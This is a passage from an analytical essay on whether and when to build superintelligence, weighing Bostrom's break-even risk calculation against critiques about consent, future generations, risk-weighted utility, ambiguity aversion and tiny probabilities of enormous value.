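The 97 percent figure is the risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy under Bostrom's assumptions. He does not call that risk acceptable, and he says the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. His paper leaves out future generations, aliens and digital minds. In the discussion that followed, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. Under the formula, a 20 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a fifth of humanity, which many people would dispute.

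The risk in his formula is the chance that AI kills everyone, which may be lower than the chance that it is misaligned. If a misaligned AI let people live out the 40 years they would have had anyway, the catastrophe ratio, b, would equal the retained share, a, and p* would be 100 percent. A commenter under Bostrom's paper worried instead that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If one catastrophe in ten gave people 1,400 years as bad as success would be good, p* would fall to 88 percent. If every catastrophe did, p* would fall to 49 percent.

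Another commenter objected that Bostrom models many rates of safety progress but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine will defeat aging within a few decades. This is a serious omission that directly affects p*. If medicine without superintelligence had a 10 percent chance of giving people now alive 1,400 years, their life expectancy under a ban would be 176 years and p* would be 87 percent. If the chance were 50 percent, p* would be 49 percent. For p* to fall to 20 percent, the chance would have to be about 79 percent, which is hard to believe on present evidence. Jones's model has the same weakness.

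Bostrom tests what happens if the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. Pauses get longer, reaching 43 years in the most dangerous case at a 1.5 percent discount rate. He agreed in the discussion that better longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but noted that progress has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed that progress up, which he considers another reason to pause late.

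Some readers proposed cryonics, the preservation of people at death in the hope of reviving them later. One pointed out that Bostrom's argument for accepting a high risk of failure applies at least as well to cryonics, which does not endanger anyone else. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but he thinks social obstacles have kept almost everyone from using them. He added that a nuclear war or a pandemic could kill many people now alive during a long wait, even if humanity eventually recovered. He thinks the person-affecting view would favor "a much slower and more risk-averse pace" if people could be safe both individually and collectively.

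### The wish that humanity continue

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, so the interests of existing people include some concern for those who come later. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the discussion. Bostrom considers love for relatives but finds that its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. Häggström points out that this leaves out anyone not yet born.

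We can add the wish to the formula by measuring it in years of a person's own life. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as Y extra years, and a restrained civilization would certainly survive. Then

p* = (1,400 − 40) / (1,400 + Y)

If Y is 1,400, the break-even risk p* is 49 percent. Lowering it to 20 percent would take a wish worth 5,400 years, which is longer than the life that success would offer. If success added only 20 years, a wish worth 40 years would lower p* to 20 percent. The wish for humanity to have a future can therefore easily outweigh a modest gain in lifespan, but it must be extremely strong to outweigh a very large one.

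Concern for future generations affects when to launch more easily than whether to launch. One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people who consider only themselves would launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Those who make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, until the risk is about 6 percent, and still expect 1,008 years.

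Commenters disagreed about how strongly people wish for humanity to continue. One noted that birth rates are falling and that politics is almost entirely about people now alive, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not judge human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. Another imagined asking politicians about a world where everyone became infertile but lived happily until death, and was confident that nearly all of them would call it a catastrophe. Both may be right, since people can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care a good deal about extinction.

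The same critic applied this reasoning to earlier generations. They were all going to die too, so by the 97 percent standard a medieval king should have accepted a 95 percent risk of human extinction for a 5 percent chance of living 1,400 years. Very few people today would endorse that choice, since it would probably have prevented their existence, but someone with a strict person-affecting view has to endorse it.

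### Consent to a shared gamble

The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy can refuse the operation, but superintelligence would impose its risk on everyone, including those who had refused. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper "says not a word about consent". He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. That is a guess, and some of the reluctance might come from doubting that anyone could offer such a life.

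In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that patients benefit from knowing the odds before they decide, and that one can study a choice's consequences without settling who should make it. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but a single figure for everyone hides disagreement between people. If success added 20 years of life, p* would be 25 percent for a young person with 60 years left and 71 percent for an old person with eight. At a 50 percent risk, the old person should favor launching and the young person should oppose it. Bostrom also argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch, because the sick and the poor have less to lose.

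Requiring consent from every individual would be too strict. Häggström acknowledges that a universal right of veto would amount to a ban, and would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer. He asks instead for democratic consent from a well-informed public, and in his reply to Bostrom for at least "a solid majority of the world's population". A majority could still impose the gamble on everyone else. A ban would also override the wishes of dying people who wanted to take the chance, though it would leave them with their existing illness rather than expose them to a new danger.

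In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that imposing risk cannot be wrong in itself, because people who drive to work might run someone over and anyone who catches an infection might pass it on. Häggström accepts that nobody needs permission for a tiny risk, noting that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster. Decker's examples therefore do not show that a 10 or 20 percent risk to everyone would be permissible without consent.

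The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter", because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns that developers could misuse such a limit by applying it separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Consent to the gamble would therefore have to cover the total risk from all the models, not just the next one.

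## Whether risk aversion favors giving up the technology

Two people can agree on how good each future would be and how likely catastrophe is, and still disagree about whether to take the gamble. In the earlier example of the town epidemic, some people would refuse the vaccine even though it would save more lives on average.

### Curved utility and caution about risk

Economists often use a single number for two different attitudes. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that in their model γ determines both how evenly people want to spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Curved utility already affects the break-even risk through the retained share, a, but someone whose utility isn't curved may still dislike gambling.

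Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, presented in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), allows this choice. It starts with the value of the worst possible outcome, then adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A function w, which rises from 0 to 1, turns the chance into the weight. If w(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected value. If w(x) = x², an even chance has a weight of only a quarter, and Sheila would choose any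 reserve that guaranteed more than 25 species.

Building the technology leads to V_M at worst and to V_S with probability 1 − p, so its risk-weighted value is

V_M + w(1 − p) × (V_S − V_M)

If relinquishing leads to V_R with certainty, building is better when

w(1 − p) > (a − b) / (1 − b)

With w(x) = x², the break-even risk is one minus the square root of the right-hand side. The table compares four attitudes to risk.

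| Retained share and catastrophe ratio | w(x) = x | w(x) = x^1.5 | w(x) = x² | w(x) = x³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0 | 10% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | 50% | 37% | 29% | 21% |
| a near 0, b = −1 | 50% | 37% | 29% | 21% |
| a near 0, b = −0.1 | 91% | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| a = 0.001, b = 0 | 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| a = 10^−22, b = 0 | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

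Risk aversion lowers the threshold only if the restrained future keeps real value or the catastrophe is worse than nothing. In the bottom row, the restrained civilization has so little value that a cautious person has almost nothing to protect. Someone would need an exponent of about 227 to refuse a 20 percent risk there, and would then value a 99 percent chance of seeing 100 species no more than seeing about ten for certain. If even the catastrophe is better than the ban (b > a), caution favors building.

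Risk aversion has a substantial effect when a restrained civilization keeps a good deal of value. If b = 0 and w(x) = x², a 20 percent risk is too high when a exceeds 0.64, whereas under expected value a would have to exceed 0.8.

### When the ban is also a gamble

These figures assume that the restrained future is certain, but it would not be. A civilization without superintelligence would still face threats from wars, plagues and its own governments. Expected value depends only on the average value of these futures, but risk-weighted value also depends on how their values are spread. In the table, each ban is worth 0.5 on average and a catastrophe is worth 0.

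| Future under the ban | p* with w(x) = x | p* with w(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| A certain value of 0.5 | 50% | 29% |
| An even chance of 1 or nothing | 50% | 50% |
| A 75 percent chance of 1 and a 25 percent chance of −1 | 50% | 65% |

In the middle row, both choices are gambles between the same two outcomes, so everyone prefers the one with the better odds. In the bottom row, the ban's worst outcome is worse than the technology's, perhaps because the institutions that enforce the ban become a lasting tyranny. A cautious person should then accept more risk from the technology than someone who maximizes expected value.

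The comparison shifts again if a misaligned AI might cause suffering on the same scale (b = −1). The expected-value threshold is then 25 percent for all three bans. With w(x) = x², the threshold is 13 percent for the certain ban and 25 percent for the ban that might end in tyranny. Risk aversion therefore gives no general reason to ban a technology. It favors whichever choice has the less terrible worst cases, which depends heavily on the unequal size of the two civilizations.

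### Pettigrew's argument for extinction

Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make that future good. Pettigrew grants the total utilitarian's measure of value, total pleasure minus total pain, and considers four possible futures for humanity. The last column gives the weight of each under w(x) = x^1.5, which is only moderately cautious. Someone with this attitude would choose 36 species for certain over Sheila's even chance of 100.

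| Future | Value, in years of blissful life | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one, but it has only about a fifth of the weight. Pettigrew imagines two charities, one that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 and one that peacefully raises it by the same amount. A donation to the first has an expected value of about a billion blissful years. A donor with w(x) = x^1.5, or anyone more cautious, should give to the second. Pettigrew expects many readers to take this as a reason to reject the utilitarian measure of value, and takes no side on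 whether they should.

The conclusion depends on which goods count. If art and knowledge made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, and their absence made the miserable one no worse, the moderately cautious donor would switch to the first charity. A donor with an exponent of 1.6 would not switch even if art and knowledge made the happy future eight times as good.

It also depends heavily on how the function treats very small probabilities. An exponent of 1.5 cuts the weight of a one-in-100,000 chance by a factor of more than 300. Choices between bird reserves are poor evidence for that kind of caution. If the happy future had a 10 percent chance and the miserable one a 0.1 percent chance, the same function would give the happy one about 21 times the weight of the other.

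Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that ending humanity is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. People could instead work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Shifting a given amount of probability from misery to happiness is better than shifting it to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. Few people would agree to end the species, so anyone trying to hasten extinction would probably have to use means such as war or engineered disease, which could make a miserable future more likely.

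A civilization that bans superintelligence and stays in one star system can suffer only on the scale of that system. Suppose superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of leading to a wonderful cosmos worth 1, a 30 percent chance of leaving it empty, and a 20 percent chance of leading to one worth −1. The expected value of building it is 0.3, but with w(x) = x², the value is 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11. If a civilization under the ban had the same odds of happiness and misery in a single star system, every value would be smaller by a factor of 10^22. A total utilitarian with this attitude to risk would therefore think the ban far better than building, and extinction better than the ban by a tiny margin.

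Someone following expected value would rank the three options in the opposite order, with building first and extinction last. The ban is never the best of the three if the odds of good and miserable futures are the same with or without the technology. But suppose the restrained civilization cut its chance of a miserable future from 20 to 10 percent and kept the same chance of a good one. For a cautious person, the ban would then overtake extinction, which otherwise has a tiny lead, and would still be much better than building. The ban is also the best option for a cautious person who refuses on principle to end humanity.

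### Whose caution should count

Pettigrew also asks whose attitude to risk should guide a decision made for everyone. In one example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch, and the leader has no time to consult the others. If she falls, they will all be badly hurt. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious when someone could be harmed.

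Buchak goes further and holds that anyone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, a paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that she thinks this default should especially guide decisions that mainly affect future people. Pettigrew considers her rule too strict, since a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think the danger outweighs the benefit. He suggests using a weighted average of everyone's risk functions. If w(x) = x and w(x) = x² each got half the weight, p* would be 38 percent when a is 0.5 and b is zero.

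The people who decide may be much less cautious than this average. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide whether to deploy transformative AI, and suspect that these people have an unusually low aversion to existential risk.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should matter so much. They think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent better explains the climbing case. Such a duty would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a willing patient without first asking how much the patient dislikes risk. If so, the real objection to building superintelligence is the lack of consent, whatever shape the risk function has.

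They also point out that a choice can change the attitudes of the people it affects. In one example, a woman can have a child now who will grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. Or she can wait and have a different child, who will grow up to love risk but will certainly have a satisfactory life. Whichever she chooses, the child's own attitude counts against her choice. Similarly, people raised in a society that banned superintelligence might find the ban timid, while people raised in one that built it might be appalled at the risk.

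### Unknown odds and the wish to make a difference

Buchak's theory takes the probabilities as given, whereas ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing them. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mixture, whichever color they bet on.

Superintelligence resembles the second urn because estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary so widely. Growiec and Prettner list some below 0.01 percent and others above 95 percent. One cautious rule is to judge each option by the least favorable estimate. Under this rule, if b is zero, building is worth about 0.05 of V_S, and a ban certain to keep more than that is better.

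But the rule must apply to the ban in the same way, and forecasts of engineered pandemics alone differ by a factor of about 140. If the least favorable estimate of the retained share is 0.01, building is better. Ambiguity aversion favors the ban most clearly when people disagree about whether a catastrophe would be worse than nothing, because the rule then uses the most negative value of b.

Some people care about how much good they do themselves, as well as how good the world is. Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas have criticized combining this concern with risk aversion. Suppose the world will be worth 10 or 0, depending on a coin toss. One action adds 2 either way, so the world will be worth 12 or 2. Another makes the world worth 3 if it would have been worth 10, and 13 if it would have been worth 0. The second action is better for the world, since it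 offers an even chance of 13 or 3 instead of 12 or 2. But the person who takes it makes the world either worse by 7 or better by 13, and a cautious person might choose the first action to avoid the loss.

The same wish can make a decision about a ban depend on what would happen by default. Suppose a = 0.5, b = 0 and w(x) = x². If the ban is the default, building makes a difference of +0.5 if it succeeds and −0.5 if it fails, and a cautious person should build only if the risk is below 29 percent. If building is the default, introducing the ban makes a difference of +0.5 if it averts a catastrophe and −0.5 if the technology would have succeeded, and the same person should introduce the ban only if the risk is above 71 percent. Between those figures, the person should keep whichever default is in place. The possible futures are the same in both cases, so anyone who cares about the future itself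 has reason to distrust that result.

### Shared and separate risks

If everyone separately took a 1 percent risk of death, about 80 million people would die, whereas a single 1 percent risk shared by everyone would probably kill nobody but might kill everyone. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Growiec and Prettner note that people may reasonably accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because survivors can have children to replace those who die. They quote Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson (2010), who argue that evolution should make people "more averse to aggregate risk than to equivalent idiosyncratic risk".

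Suppose each adult leaves either one or three surviving offspring, with equal chances. If each adult's outcome is independent, a large population doubles every generation and grows about a million-fold in 20 generations. If good and bad generations strike everyone together, a typical run has ten good and ten bad generations, and the population grows by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. A safer way of life that always left 1.8 offspring would multiply the population by about 127,000, which is worse than the independent gamble but usually better than the shared one.

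Later research complicates this picture. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, find conditions under which shared risk to fertility at young ages makes a population grow faster, while shared risk at older ages makes it grow more slowly. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* separates ordinary variation in birth and death rates from disasters that cut the population suddenly. Extinction is the extreme case, and no later growth can make up for it.

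This evidence explains why people might fear shared risks more, but it can't show whether they should. The growth argument also concerns risks that recur over many generations, whereas a transition to superintelligence would happen once. The argument applies more directly to a policy of accepting a shared risk with every new technology.

Growiec and Prettner suggest raising the discount rate to reflect extra concern about extinction. In their results for 30 percent growth, raising the rate from 3 to 5 percent lowers the tolerable risk from 45 to 34 percent at γ = 1, but leaves it at about 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5. A more direct method is to count the simultaneous loss of everyone as a harm in itself. If that harm made b equal to −0.5, and a were 0.5, p* would fall from 50 to 33 percent.

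### Tiny chances of enormous value

Even with risk aversion, the break-even risk stays near 100 percent if a civilization that gives up the technology keeps almost none of the possible value and a catastrophe is worth zero. By the naive estimate, a civilization should give up a secure future on Earth for a one-in-10^21 chance of settling 10^22 star systems, because the gamble is worth ten star systems on average. If we model risk aversion by squaring the chance of success, w(x) = x², the civilization should still accept a chance slightly better than one in 100 billion.

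In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how hard it is to avoid such conclusions. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 99.8 percent, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21.

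Three responses are possible, and Beckstead and Thomas find all of them unattractive. A "timid" theory rejects one of the trades, however large the prize. A "reckless" theory accepts the final ticket. The third response is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Buchak's theory is reckless unless utility has an upper limit, because it gives some weight to any chance above zero, and a large enough prize can make up for a small weight.

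An upper limit on value avoids recklessness but can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is already near the limit, and benefiting everyone alive adds almost nothing. So it may be better to choose an action that would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

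Recklessness has a drawback too, since it implies that any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any certain finite payoff. Someone who accepted this would care less about the size of the cosmos than about whether building or banning the technology gave the better chance of an infinite future.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for the reckless answer without assuming that expected value is the right rule. It relies on the principle that if a certain good outcome is better than a 90 percent chance of an outcome twice as good, doubling both values should not change the ranking. Anyone who accepts this principle but rejects recklessness must hold that, at some point, a tiny gain in probability matters more than any increase in the prize. Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition against long shots, because people often treat even a 1 percent risk as zero. In one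 experiment he cites, many people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

He considers the objection that maximizing expected value works out well only over many choices, and nobody lives long enough to make that many. He answers that many people make moral choices, so even unlikely gambles eventually succeed somewhere. That answer is weaker for superintelligence, because if humanity gambles on it and loses, it can't try again. The answer would be stronger if many other civilizations faced the same choice.

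The alternative is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The simplest version fails because someone can divide any outcome into versions so specific that each has a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas improve it by ignoring only the extreme best and worst outcomes, except to break ties. But any cutoff is arbitrary. With a cutoff of one in 100,000, people should ignore a chance just below it but might stake everything on a chance just above it.

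Such a cutoff would change few decisions about superintelligence, because it would lower the naive threshold only to 99.999 percent. Even someone who is 95 percent confident of disaster leaves a one in 20 chance of success, which is far above the cutoff. The cutoff would matter if success were very unlikely to let people settle other star systems. Someone who put that chance at one in a million could ignore it and judge superintelligence only by how much it would improve life on Earth.

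Ignoring very small probabilities can also make a ban less attractive. If goodness has a low upper limit and the badness of suffering has none, a one-in-10^20 chance that a catastrophe leads to a universe full of suffering can lower p* from 50 percent to 0.5 percent. Ignoring that chance would return p* to 50 percent. Beckstead and Thomas consider such a rule untenable because it treats any amount of suffering with a probability just below the cutoff as no worse than a trivial amount with a probability just above it.
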